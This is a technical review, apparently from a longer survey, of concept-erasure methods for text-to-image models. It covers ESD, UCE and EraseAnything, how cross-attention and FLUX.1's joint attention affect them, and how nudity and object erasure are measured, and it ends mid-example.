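# Concept erasure beyond U-Net diffusion models

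## How concept erasure works and why it relied on cross-attention

Concept erasure changes a trained image generator, or intervenes while it runs, so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept, called the target concept. The target may be an object, a painter's style, a person or a kind of content such as nudity. Many methods also need an anchor concept, a harmless substitute that the model should draw instead, such as "art" in place of a living illustrator's name.

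Concept erasure developed because text-to-image models learn unwanted material from the huge collections of captioned web pictures used to train them. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, list copyrighted styles, explicit material and private images. By 2023, the two obvious remedies, filtering the model's output and filtering its training data, had both fallen short. The first version of Stable Diffusion, the most widely used open model of the time, shipped with a filter that censored unsafe images, but the code was public and anyone could switch the filter off. For version 2.0, the developers trained again on filtered data, which took about 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, ran the same 4,703 risky prompts through versions 1.4 and 2.0. A nudity detector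 found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

An erasure method has two conflicting aims, which are to remove the target and to leave everything else unchanged. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a model that outputs noise for every prompt has erased the target and an unedited model preserves everything else. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Unlearning*, write the task as a constrained problem: keep the probability of a target-related output below a small threshold and, subject to that, change the model's other behaviour as little as possible and with as little computation as possible. They give separate weight to prompts that are close to the target but not part of it, because over-erasure is most likely there. If the target is Van Gogh, those would be prompts for other painters of his period.

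### Denoising with and without the prompt

Stable Diffusion follows the latent diffusion design of Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An autoencoder first compresses each training image into a smaller array of numbers, the latent. The training procedure then mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into the latent to give a noisy version $z_t$, where $t$ records how much noise went in. A U-Net, the convolutional network that does the denoising, learns to predict that noise:

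$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $c$ is the prompt after a text encoder (CLIP, in Stable Diffusion 1) has turned it into vectors. Generation starts from pure noise. The U-Net predicts the noise and the sampler removes some of it. These two steps repeat some tens of times, and then a decoder turns the cleaned latent into pixels.

In practice each repetition needs two predictions. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to work both with and without a condition, simply by replacing the condition with an empty token at random during training. At generation time the sampler combines the prompted and the unprompted prediction (with $t$ left out for brevity):

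$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\,[\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\,]$$

The bracketed term is the part of the prediction that comes from the prompt. Classifier-free guidance amplifies this term by setting $\alpha$ above 1, which makes images follow the prompt more closely but vary less. When Gandikota and colleagues amplified the term tenfold and passed it through the image decoder, they could see the style or attributes named in the prompt. If a concept's contribution is available as the difference between two predictions, one can also try to subtract it.

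### Cross-attention as the way in for text

A U-Net is built for pictures and has no natural place for words. Rombach and colleagues added cross-attention layers, in which image features look up information in the text:

$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \quad K = W_K\,c, \quad V = W_V\,c, \qquad \text{output} = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each image position has a query $Q$, computed from the current image features $\varphi(z_t)$, and each prompt token has a key $K$ and a value $V$. The match between query and key determines how strongly a token affects a given position, and the value is what the token adds there. The constant $d$ only keeps the numbers in a sensible range.

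This arrangement is convenient for removing a concept. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ multiply only text vectors. These vectors do not depend on the picture, so the same $c$ enters every cross-attention layer at every denoising step. The operation is also linear, so an editor can calculate in advance what a changed matrix will do to a given word.

Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar images of a car, only one of which had the word "car" in its prompt. Cross-attention layers contributed to the car when the word was present, while self-attention layers, which relate image features only to each other, contributed in both cases. So the prompt enters the model through cross-attention, but the model also stores information about what a car looks like elsewhere, which limits every method that edits cross-attention alone.

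### ESD: training against the model's own prediction

Two recipes from 2023 shaped most of what followed. The first, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, is the method of Gandikota and colleagues. They start from the distribution they would like the edited model to have:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The symbol $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the edited ones and $c$ now for the target concept. An image becomes less likely the more confidently the original model would label it as $c$, and $\eta$ sets how severe the penalty is. Bayes' rule turns $P(c \mid x)$ into a ratio of quantities that the diffusion model already estimates. Taking the gradient of the logarithm and rewriting the gradients as noise predictions gives the training target:

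$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,[\,\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing)\,]$$

This is the guidance formula with a minus sign, which is why it is called negative guidance. At $\eta = 1$, the new prompted prediction is as far from the unprompted one as the old prediction was, but in the opposite direction. If the unprompted prediction has not changed, ordinary guidance at generation time then multiplies this reversed difference by $\alpha$.

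Training requires only the name of the concept, not a set of images. The edited copy of the model generates a partly denoised picture from the target prompt. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The formula combines the two predictions, and a squared-error loss trains the edited copy's prediction to match the result. A thousand of these updates, each using one picture, are enough.

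Which weights to train depends on the concept. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers and mostly affects prompts that name the target. ESD-u trains everything else in the U-Net and removes the concept more globally. When used to erase Van Gogh's style, ESD-u also removed parts of that style from other artists' styles, so the paper recommends ESD-x for styles. Erasing nudity calls for ESD-u, since models often generate nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

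For style, Gandikota and colleagues asked 13 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely it was that an image came from the same artist as five real works. Images from the unedited model averaged 3.21, and images generated after ESD-x averaged 1.12. Genuine works by the artist averaged only 3.85, which suggests that style is hard to pin down. Raising $\eta$ erases more of the target concept but also does more damage to unrelated ones. On nudity, $\eta = 1$ removed 83% of cases and lowered recognition accuracy on unrelated objects by 7%, while $\eta = 10$ removed 92% and lowered it by 34%. Nothing in the loss protects other concepts, a gap that *CRCE* (2025), a later erasure method, sets out to address.

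### UCE: solving for new keys and values

The second recipe does without training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, compute new key and value matrices directly, which makes their method, UCE, a closed-form edit. The editor draws up a list $E$ of concepts to erase and a list $P$ of concepts to preserve. For each erased concept $c_i$ the desired output is whatever the old matrix gave for the anchor concept $c_*$, so $v_i^* = W^{\text{old}} c_*$. The new matrix $W$ should minimise

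$$\sum_{c_i \in E}\|W c_i - v_i^*\|_2^2 \;+\; \sum_{c_j \in P}\|W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\|_2^2$$

The first sum moves the erased words onto their anchors. The second keeps the preserved words where they were. Since the whole expression is quadratic in $W$, one can set its derivative to zero and solve, as in ordinary linear regression:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^{T} + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^{T} + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

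Editing a layer means running the same calculation once for the keys and once for the values. The full edit takes less than a minute. Without a third term in the loss, the inverse exists only if the listed concepts together span the text-vector space. *Empty SPACE* (2026), a sparse successor to UCE, writes the loss with this term, which guarantees that the inverse exists.

UCE's main advance over TIME, an earlier closed-form method, was the explicit preservation list. TIME penalised all changes to the matrix equally, and an edit that made more of the generated doctors female could also affect images of teachers. UCE lets the editor put teachers on the list to limit this effect.

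UCE did much better than ESD-u on objects. Over ten ImageNet classes, a classifier recognised the erased object in 78.2% of images from the original model, 12.6% after ESD-u and 2.6% after UCE. Accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 78.2% to 63.2% with ESD-u but was 79.8% with UCE. UCE did worse on nudity, as one would expect from a method that edits only the response to words. It cut detections by 49%, while ESD-u cut them by 64%. UCE could erase about 100 artists at once without much damage, but at 500 the model's general image quality collapsed, with or without a preservation list.

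Both recipes date from roughly 2023 to 2024, when "text-to-image model" in this literature nearly always meant Stable Diffusion. Later methods refined them for the same family of models. MACE (2024), for example, trains a LoRA, a small low-rank addition to the frozen weights, for each concept and merges up to 100 of these with a closed-form step. The next version of the base model, *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), had a U-Net three times larger and a second text encoder, but the text still came in through cross-attention.

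### What later generators changed

Later transformers moved away from cross-attention by treating text and image as one sequence. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, argue that feeding a fixed text representation into the model, for instance by cross-attention, is not ideal. Their model lets information flow both ways between text and image tokens. Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 works similarly, as Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025) describe in *FLUX.1 Kontext*. *Z-Image* (2025) describes its model in the full title as a "Single-Stream Diffusion Transformer", in which text and image share the same weights. Among other models, Infinity and Janus-Pro generate images as tokens, and CogVideoX, HunyuanVideo and Wan generate video.

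| Model | How text reaches the image | Training objective | Text encoder | Usual number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1, for comparison | Cross-attention in a U-Net | Predict the noise | CLIP | About 50 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Joint attention, separate weights for text and image | Flow matching | Two CLIP models and T5 | Tens |
| FLUX.1 | Joint attention, dual-stream then single-stream blocks | Flow matching | CLIP and T5 | Tens; 1 to 4 in the distilled [schnell] version |
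| Z-Image | Joint attention, single-stream blocks | Flow matching | Qwen3, a large language model | Tens; 8 in the distilled Turbo version |
| Infinity | Cross-attention in a transformer | Predict the image tokens of the next, finer scale | Flan-T5 | About a dozen scales |
| Janus-Pro | Prompt tokens come before image tokens in one sequence | Predict the next token | None separate: the language model takes in the prompt itself | 576 image tokens |
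| CogVideoX | Joint attention over text and video tokens | Diffusion, predicting a mix of noise and clean video | T5 | About 50 |
| HunyuanVideo | Joint attention, dual-stream then single-stream blocks | Flow matching | A multimodal language model and CLIP | About 50 |
| Wan | Cross-attention in a transformer | Flow matching | umT5, a multilingual T5 | About 50 |

The U-Net and cross-attention are independent design choices, although they arrived together in Stable Diffusion. Infinity and Wan are transformers, and both keep separate cross-attention layers in which image or video features query the text. UCE's algebra does not refer to a U-Net, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) classes the method as usable on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. The same paper rules out MACE for autoregressive generators because MACE also depends on a diffusion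 denoising schedule. Even where a method's formula applies, it may not erase the concept, since a different text encoder may spread a concept over its tokens differently.

Joint attention causes a more basic problem for UCE. Each block now updates the text vectors using the image, so the $c$ in the least-squares problem describes only what enters the first block. ESD is less tied to the architecture, because its formula needs a prompted and an unprompted prediction, and these need not be predictions of noise. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes how an earlier method, EraseAnything, applies the same loss to the velocities that a flow-matching model predicts. But ESD has no ready-made choice of which weights to fine-tune in the newer models, because they no longer divide into cross-attention layers and everything else.

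The models in the remaining columns complicate erasure in other ways. Guidance distillation, which Batifol and colleagues used for the open-weight version of FLUX.1 Kontext, trains a model to produce in one pass what normally takes two, one with the prompt and one without. ESD reverses the difference between those two passes, and a distilled model no longer provides that difference directly. A few-step model has hardly any intermediate stages that could supply partly denoised images. Token-by-token generators don't predict noise.

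### How researchers measure success

Erasing nudity is the standard safety test. Researchers generate images from the 4,703 I2P prompts and count the exposed body parts flagged by a detector, usually NudeNet. ESD-u reduced the count for Stable Diffusion 1.4 by 83%, from 796 to 134. The UCE paper, however, reports a 64% drop for ESD-u, also measured with NudeNet on I2P. Neither paper explains the gap. Different detector settings or random seeds could produce one, but whatever the cause, percentages from different papers can't be safely compared. Gandikota and colleagues also noticed that the detector had a high false-positive rate for one class of body part, and they had to check those images by hand.

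Researchers usually test the erasure of objects and styles with an image classifier. Kim and Qi define an "erasure success rate" as the share of images in which the classifier still finds the target, so a lower rate, despite the name, means a more successful erasure. The rate has to be compared with the unedited model's. The classifier recognised "cassette player" in 0.6% of images after ESD-u, but in only 15.6% before it. For "church", the rate fell from 73.8% to 54.2%, and inspection showed that ESD-u had tended to remove the crosses and leave the buildings, a partial change that a single label cannot express. Later studies often use a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures and doesn't need a fixed list of classes, but the result then depends on the wording of the question and on that model's own errors.

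Researchers use two further scores as proxies for preservation, normally computing both on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. CLIP score uses the CLIP model to measure how well an image matches its prompt. It is a coarse measure of quality. In the UCE paper, Stable Diffusion's images score 31.32 and the real COCO photographs score 30.41, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a better image. It may also miss damage to things that COCO captions rarely mention, such as the neighbouring painters.

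FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the statistics of a large set of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. ESD-u improved FID from 14.50 to 13.68. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that this is because COCO contains no nudity, so removing nudity makes the model's images slightly more like COCO's. FID also doesn't measure how individual images change. When UCE erased 100 artists instead of one, FID barely moved (14.37 to 15.09), but LPIPS, which here measures how much each image differs from the original model's image for the same prompt and seed, rose from 0.05 to 0.30. FID and CLIP score can also disagree. In tests by Esser and colleagues on ImageNet, the training variant with the highest CLIP score had an FID of 80.41, while one with nearly the same CLIP score had an FID of 44.39.

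All the erasure tests above share a weakness, which is that the prompts are fixed in advance. Feng and colleagues separate two quantities. One is the average chance that the target appears over a standard set of prompts $\Pi_T$. The other is the worst case over a family $\mathfrak{Q}_T$ that also contains paraphrased and otherwise altered versions of them:

$$R_T = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \Pi_T}[h(x)], \qquad R_T^{\text{rob}} = \sup_{\Pi \in \mathfrak{Q}_T} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \Pi}[h(x)]$$

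where $h(x)$ is the expected degree to which the target is present in the model's output for prompt $x$. A detector count on I2P estimates only the first. The second can be much larger. Kim and Qi describe attacks that search for a prompt, sometimes one with no meaning to a human reader, until an erased Stable Diffusion draws the target again, and some of these never touch the diffusion model during the search. The original ESD paper had claimed that users could not circumvent its edit even with the weights in hand.

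## FLUX.1: text and image in one joint attention

*EraseAnything* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presented the first erasure method designed for flow-matching transformers, using FLUX.1 [dev], an open-weight version of FLUX.1. Both the method and the failures that led to it depend on how text influences the image inside this model.

### Inside the blocks

FLUX.1 encodes the prompt twice. CLIP condenses it into a single vector, which the model combines with the timestep and uses to rescale the activations in its blocks. T5 keeps the detail by turning the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one per token, up to 256 in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The autoencoder shrinks a 512 by 512 image to a 64 by 64 latent, which the model groups into 2 by 2 patches, giving 32 × 32 = 1,024 image tokens.

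The tokens first pass through the dual-stream blocks. Here the text tokens $C$ and the image tokens $Z$ each have their own query, key and value matrices. The block computes both sets and joins them end to end, as Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uni-AdaVD*, set out:

$$Q = [W_{Q,T}C\,;\,W_{Q,I}Z], \quad K = [W_{K,T}C\,;\,W_{K,I}Z], \quad V = [W_{V,T}C\,;\,W_{V,I}Z]$$

A single attention operation, $\operatorname{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d})\,V$, then runs over the whole sequence. The block splits the result into text and image parts, passes each through its own feed-forward layer, and adds the output to the tokens it started with. Each block therefore updates both the text and the image before passing them to the next.

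The later, single-stream blocks take text and image as one sequence from the start and apply the same matrices to every token. Attention is still joint, but none of the weights are specific to text. After the last block, the model discards the text tokens and computes its prediction from the image tokens.

With 256 text tokens and 1,024 image tokens, the attention map has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, or about 1.6 million entries, and FLUX.1 computes one such map for each of its 24 attention heads. (Gao and colleagues explain the 1,280 as the prompt length plus the "head dimension", which must be a slip.) Each row belongs to a token that is gathering information and each column to a token that supplies it. *DCEdit* (2025), a paper on image editing, divides the map into four parts:

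| Row (query) | Column (key) | Entries per head | Share of the map | Counterpart in Stable Diffusion's U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Text | 262,144 | 16% | Cross-attention |
| Text | Image | 262,144 | 16% | None |
| Image | Image | 1,048,576 | 64% | Self-attention |
| Text | Text | 65,536 | 4% | None |

FLUX.1 still has something like cross-attention, as a block of entries inside a larger attention map, but two differences from the original matter for erasure. In a U-Net, an image position's attention weights over the prompt always add up to 1, whereas in FLUX.1 they add up to 1 over text and image together, so attention taken away from a word can go to other parts of the image as well as to other words. Text positions in FLUX.1 also attend to the image, which undermines UCE's advance calculation after the first block. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion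 Transformers* (2026) infers from this two-way exchange that the text vectors carry information about the current state of the image.

Zhou and colleagues tested which part of the text stream determines what the model draws. When they swapped the text values between a "cat" prompt and a "dog" prompt in FLUX.1, the animal changed. Swapping the keys had little effect. Both results are expected from the attention formula.

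### The first transfers

Gao and colleagues adapted several Stable Diffusion erasure methods to FLUX.1 [dev], including ESD, UCE and EAP, a 2024 training method that looks for the concepts an edit would damage most and protects them. FLUX has no cross-attention layers, so they applied methods such as ESD and UCE to the query and key matrices of its dual-stream blocks. They avoided the value matrices, which had proved numerically too sensitive to train.

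The edited models still produced nudity. Gao and colleagues call this "concept residue", meaning that an edit only partly removes its target. The follow-up paper *EraseAnything++* (2026) uses the term the same way. On the 4,703 I2P prompts, NudeNet detected 605 exposed body parts in images from the unedited model, 506 after ESD and 386 after EAP.

UCE reduced the count to 173, the lowest of any method in the comparison, but it also damaged images unrelated to the erased concept. FID on COCO captions rose from 21.32 to 30.71 and CLIP score fell from 30.87 to 24.56. ESD and EAP stayed within about two and a half points of the original model on both metrics, but left more residue of the concept.

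### What a word's column contains

In the attention map, the column for the word "soccer" includes 1,024 rows for image tokens. Arranging these as a 32 by 32 grid gives a heat map of where the word affects the image. Gao and colleagues found that these maps pick out the right region in FLUX.1, much as cross-attention maps do in Stable Diffusion. When they set the column to zero while the model was generating an image for "A child is kicking soccer", the ball disappeared.

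Deleting the columns of a concept's tokens can erase the concept without training, but the method fails easily. The operator has to know which tokens to delete, and misspellings and synonyms have different tokens. When a prompt named a shoe brand twice, the shoes still appeared even after Gao and colleagues had deleted the columns of both mentions. *Z-Erase* (2026) reports that column deletion is equally effective and equally brittle in single-stream models.

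Zhou and colleagues' results suggest why. They set the value vectors of chosen tokens to zero, which has the same effect on the attention output as deleting the columns, because the output is a sum of attention weights times values and a term vanishes if either factor is zero. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, removing the content words was enough to erase Snoopy. In FLUX.1, neither removing the content words nor removing the end-of-text tokens reliably erased the target. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to T5, in which every token can draw on every other, so a word's meaning spreads over the whole prompt. The CLIP vector may also contribute, since it reaches the blocks without passing through the attention map and deleting columns does not affect it.

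### EraseAnything step by step

Gao and colleagues therefore trained the model to ignore the target, using a LoRA, which changes a weight matrix $W$ to $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. The LoRA applies only to the text-side queries and keys of the dual-stream blocks and takes up 3.57 MB per concept. It is trained with four losses, two for erasing the target and two for preserving other content.

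**The ESD loss on velocities.** A flow-matching model learns from mixtures of image and noise, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$, where $x_0$ is the image latent and $x_1$ is pure noise. It predicts the velocity $x_1 - x_0$, which the sampler follows backwards from noise to image. ESD's negative guidance carries over with velocities in place of noise predictions. Gao and colleagues' printed equation subtracts a number from a vector and can't be meant literally. Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, give a clean version:

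$$v_{\text{tgt}} = v_{\theta^*}(x_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,[\,v_{\theta^*}(x_t, c) - v_{\theta^*}(x_t, \varnothing)\,], \qquad L_{\text{esd}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|v_\theta(x_t, c) - v_{\text{tgt}}\|_2^2$$

The symbols are those of the original ESD formula, and EraseAnything always uses $\eta = 1$.

**The attention regulariser.** This loss adds up the entries in the target word's columns, so training pushes them towards zero:

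$$L_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{target tokens}} A_{\cdot j}$$

Early attempts failed because the target word was always in the same position in the prompt, and the LoRA overfitted to that position. Gao and colleagues therefore shuffle the prompt's words at every step. They justify this with a test in which FLUX.1 generated much the same content from a scrambled prompt, although they report that the results varied between explicit and ordinary images.

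**The reconstruction loss.** To protect the rest of the prompt, such as "girl" in "a nude girl", Gao and colleagues generate six to ten images from the full prompt with the original model. They then train the LoRA on these images with the ordinary flow-matching loss, $\|(x_1 - x_0) - v_\theta(x_t, c)\|_2^2$, where $c$ now stands for the full prompt. The images also contain the target, so this loss probably counteracts some of the erasure.

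**The reverse self-contrastive loss.** A handful of pictures cannot protect concepts that don't appear in them. Gao and colleagues would have liked to choose further concepts by their similarity to the target, but T5's vectors for single words are a poor guide to similarity. They ask GPT-4o for the words instead. For "nude" it returned, among others, "cloud", "hot" and "image", in three grades of distance from the target. A dictionary tool supplies one synonym. The model then draws from the same starting noise several times, with each of these words in turn in the target's place, and the training code records the attention map of the word. With $F^{un}$ for the map of the target, $F^{syn}$ for that of the synonym and $F^{k_i}$ for those of the $K = 3$ unrelated words, the loss is

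$$L_{\text{rsc}} = \log \frac{\exp(F^{un} \cdot F^{syn} / \tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(F^{un} \cdot F^{k_i} / \tau)}$$

This loss reverses the usual contrastive loss, which would draw a word towards its synonyms, and aims to make the model treat "nude" like any unrelated word. The paper prints the fraction the other way up, which would undo the reversal, so the version above follows the paper's stated aim. The temperature $\tau$, set to 0.07, controls how much the most similar unrelated words dominate the sum.

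**The two levels.** Erasure and preservation compete for the same small LoRA, and Gao and colleagues formulate this as one optimisation nested in another:

$$\min\; (L_{\text{lora}} + L_{\text{rsc}})(\Delta\theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta\theta^* = \arg\min_{\Delta\theta}\, (L_{\text{esd}} + L_{\text{attn}})(\Delta\theta)$$

$L_{\text{lora}}$ is the reconstruction loss and $\Delta\theta$ the LoRA. Read strictly, the formulation requires solving the erasure problem first, then choosing the solution that preserves most. The actual algorithm is simpler and alternates one step on the two erasure losses with one step on the two preservation losses at half the learning rate. Training lasts 1,000 steps.

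### Results and ablation

EraseAnything lowered the nudity count from 605 to 199, a little less than UCE, and hardly affected ordinary pictures. FID was 21.75, against 21.32 for the unedited model, and CLIP score was 30.24, against 30.87.

Gao and colleagues also erased ten objects, ten abstractions (mostly painters' styles) and ten relationships such as "kiss". They compared their method with Concept Ablation, a 2023 method that trains the model to respond to a target prompt as it would to an anchor prompt. A CLIP classifier still recognised the erased objects in 12.5% of cases with their method and 14.8% with Concept Ablation. When the prompt used a synonym, the rates were 18.6% and 27.3%. Their method also preserved unrelated concepts slightly better, with 91.7% recognised against 89.2%.

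For the ablation, they erased 50 celebrities one at a time and checked 50 others with a purpose-trained recognition network:

| Losses used | Erased celebrities still recognised | Other celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ESD and attention | 15.3% | 82.1% |
| ESD and reconstruction | 20.5% | 77.9% |
| ESD and contrastive | 16.1% | 85.6% |
| Attention and contrastive | 18.6% | 81.7% |
| Attention, reconstruction and contrastive | 15.8% | 80.2% |
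| All four | 14.9% | 88.5% |

The two erasure losses account for nearly all of the erasure. Adding both preservation losses improves erasure by only 0.4 points but raises recognition of the other celebrities by 6.4. Most of that benefit seems to come from the contrastive loss. ESD with the reconstruction loss is the worst pair in both columns, which fits the suspicion that training on pictures of the target brings some of it back. The table has no row for ESD alone. It also has no measure of random variation, so differences of a point or less mean little.

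EraseAnything doesn't scale well to many concepts. It uses a separate LoRA for each concept, and combining them at full strength distorts the images. Gao and colleagues therefore scale the weights to add up to 1, but with ten concepts each LoRA then works at a tenth of its strength. In *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) later recovered erased content from FLUX.1 models treated with existing erasure methods.

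### Attention redirection

EraseAnything trains the model to attend less to a word but doesn't control where the attention goes instead. *Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection* (Schechter, Gal and colleagues, 2026) redirects it to an artificial token. The method adds this one token to the prompt side of the attention, with its own key and value in every layer, and leaves all of FLUX.1's weights unchanged.

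The key of this "eraser" token starts as a scaled copy of the target word's key, so it immediately competes for the same attention. Training uses ten prompts and ten generated images per concept and adjusts only the eraser keys and the scale. The loss combines a term that reduces attention to the target word, a term that preserves the attention maps of all other words, and the ordinary flow-matching loss on the ten images.

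During training, the eraser carries the target's value vector, so attention can move from the word to the eraser without changing the picture, and the model can still reconstruct images of the target correctly. The erasure happens afterwards, when Schechter and colleagues replace that value with the value of a neutral concept. The model then draws a person instead of Spiderman, or a hammer instead of a chain saw. Zhou and colleagues' cat-and-dog experiment helps explain why changing the value is so effective. Because the method only inserts a value that the model has computed itself, it avoids the instability that Gao and colleagues encountered when they trained value matrices.

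*Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection* tests erasure on 25 characters, objects and celebrities. For characters and objects, two of the ten test prompts describe the target without naming it. Recognition accuracy on the erased concepts was 0.141. Schechter and colleagues also attached the trained erasers, without retraining, to copies of FLUX.1 that had since been fine-tuned on other pictures. On a subset of ten concepts, accuracy was 0.194, practically the same as the 0.20 for those categories in the original model. Gao and colleagues used different prompts and a different way of recognising the target, so these figures don't show which method erases more.

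If the weights are open, anyone can recover the original model by running it without the extra token. A separate LoRA file has the same weakness, but a developer can merge a LoRA into the weights before releasing them.

### Architecture or porting?

Gao and colleagues blame the failure of the older methods on the move from U-Net to transformer. The best evidence for this is a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, who applied ESD to three models and measured the results with the same detector. ESD cut nudity detections by 80% in Stable Diffusion 1.4, 45% in Stable Diffusion 3 and 18% in FLUX.1. But these models also differ in their text encoders and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the attention design.

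The results for UCE point to the porting instead. Three groups have measured how much each method reduces nudity in FLUX.1 on I2P prompts:

| Study | Measure | Unedited | ESD | UCE | EraseAnything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Exposed body parts, 4,703 prompts | 605 | 506 (−16%) | 173 (−71%) | 199 (−67%) |
| Zhou and colleagues | NudeNet detections | 460 | 375 (−18%) | 162 (−65%) | 126 (−73%) |
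| Grebe and colleagues | Unsafe images, 931 prompts | 20.2% | 17.6% (−13%) | 18.7% (−7%) | 17.7% (−12%) |

UCE is the strongest eraser in Gao and colleagues' study and the weakest in Grebe and colleagues', but the two groups tested different edits, which had different side effects. Gao and colleagues changed queries and keys inside the dual-stream blocks, and their UCE was the most destructive method they tried. Grebe and colleagues changed only the layers through which text enters the model, and their version disturbed ordinary pictures less than any other method in their nudity test. The figures for EraseAnything also vary widely, although Grebe and colleagues used the published checkpoint. The sets of prompts differ, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap between a 67% reduction and a 12% reduction.

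The target matters at least as much. In Grebe and colleagues' tests, the same ports that barely reduced nudity removed well-defined subjects almost completely. Out of 100 images for each prompt, Albert Einstein remained recognisable in one after ESD and in none after UCE. The cartoon character Stitch was recognisable in none after either method, and UCE preserved other characters better than any competing method. The prompt states a subject's name, so an edit to the text side can intercept it. Prompts can often produce nudity without naming it, which is why erasing it called for ESD-u even in Stable Diffusion.

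Grebe and colleagues' own velocity-based method, GEM, trains a LoRA on the queries and keys of the dual-stream blocks, the same part of the model that Gao and colleagues chose for their ports of ESD. It reduces the rate of unsafe images from 20.2% to 6.8%. Those weights are evidently sufficient for much stronger erasure than the ports achieve, given a different loss and training schedule. It is therefore doubtful that the ports fail on nudity because they train too few weights or the wrong ones.

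Closed-form edits can also work in FLUX.1. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) shows images in which UCE leaves recognisable traces of a cassette player, a church or a golf ball, while another formula removes them. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) follows UCE in editing embedding layers and reports strong erasure of objects, styles and celebrities. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image* (2026) describes a method that transfers to FLUX.1 without additional training.

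Joint attention makes older erasure methods harder to port because it removes the layers they were written for. It doesn't make erasure impossible, and most of the reported failures can't be attributed to it alone. The failure most likely to reflect a real limit is ESD's on nudity, which three separate studies found it reduced by between 13% and 18%. Ported versions of ESD and UCE are still the standard baselines, most recently in *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026). A new method's lead over "UCE on FLUX" is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which layers its version of UCE edits.

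## T5 and other language models as text encoders

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 encode text with both CLIP and T5, a Google language model. T5's vectors behave differently from CLIP's, which causes problems for some erasure methods before the text reaches any attention layer of the image model.

OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million captioned pictures. A text encoder condenses each caption into one vector, and an image encoder does the same for each picture. Training makes the vectors of matching pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. Captions of similar pictures therefore end up with similar vectors, and the words in them roughly do too. An erasure method can use this similarity as a rough measure of how closely two concepts are related.

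T5 was trained only on text. Training deletes short spans from a passage, the encoder turns the remaining text into one vector per token, and a decoder predicts the missing words. This task does not reward the encoder for giving similar words similar vectors, because the decoder only needs to be able to extract the information, which can be at any position in the passage.

### The nearest neighbours of "nude"

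Gao and colleagues tried using T5's vectors to measure how similar words are. They encoded the word "nude", compared the result with the tokenizer's vocabulary of more than 30,000 words, and found that the three closest were "lean", "deer" and "girl". When they asked GPT-4o for synonyms instead, it returned "bare", "naked" and "unclothed".

This evidence is weak because the test covers only one word. It also has no matching search with CLIP, so CLIP's advantage is an assumption here. T5 was trained on passages, so a single word is an unusual input, and T5's vectors may separate meanings better in full sentences.

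Gao and colleagues also object to the size of T5's output. A full-length prompt gives 256 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, against 77 vectors of 768 numbers for CLIP, or about 18 times as much data. They conclude that searching the vocabulary at every training step would take too much computation. But a search over single words needs only one vector per word, which makes T5's output only about five times as large as CLIP's, so the poor neighbours look like the bigger obstacle.

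Both problems affect methods that search the vocabulary for concepts related to the target, as EAP does to choose what to protect. Real-Era, another 2024 method, looks for associated concepts to remove leftover traces of the target. If the search returns neighbours like "deer", EAP could protect the wrong words and Real-Era could erase them. UCE avoids the problem because the operator writes its lists, and ESD avoids it because it uses no lists.

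### What context does to a closed-form edit

UCE has a different difficulty, since it treats a concept as a single vector. Take an invented encoder whose vectors have three components, and suppose that the old matrix leaves every vector as it is. The target word on its own is $(1,0,0)$. The edit should redirect it to the anchor, $(0,1,0)$, while preserving $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. One matrix does all of this exactly:

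$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

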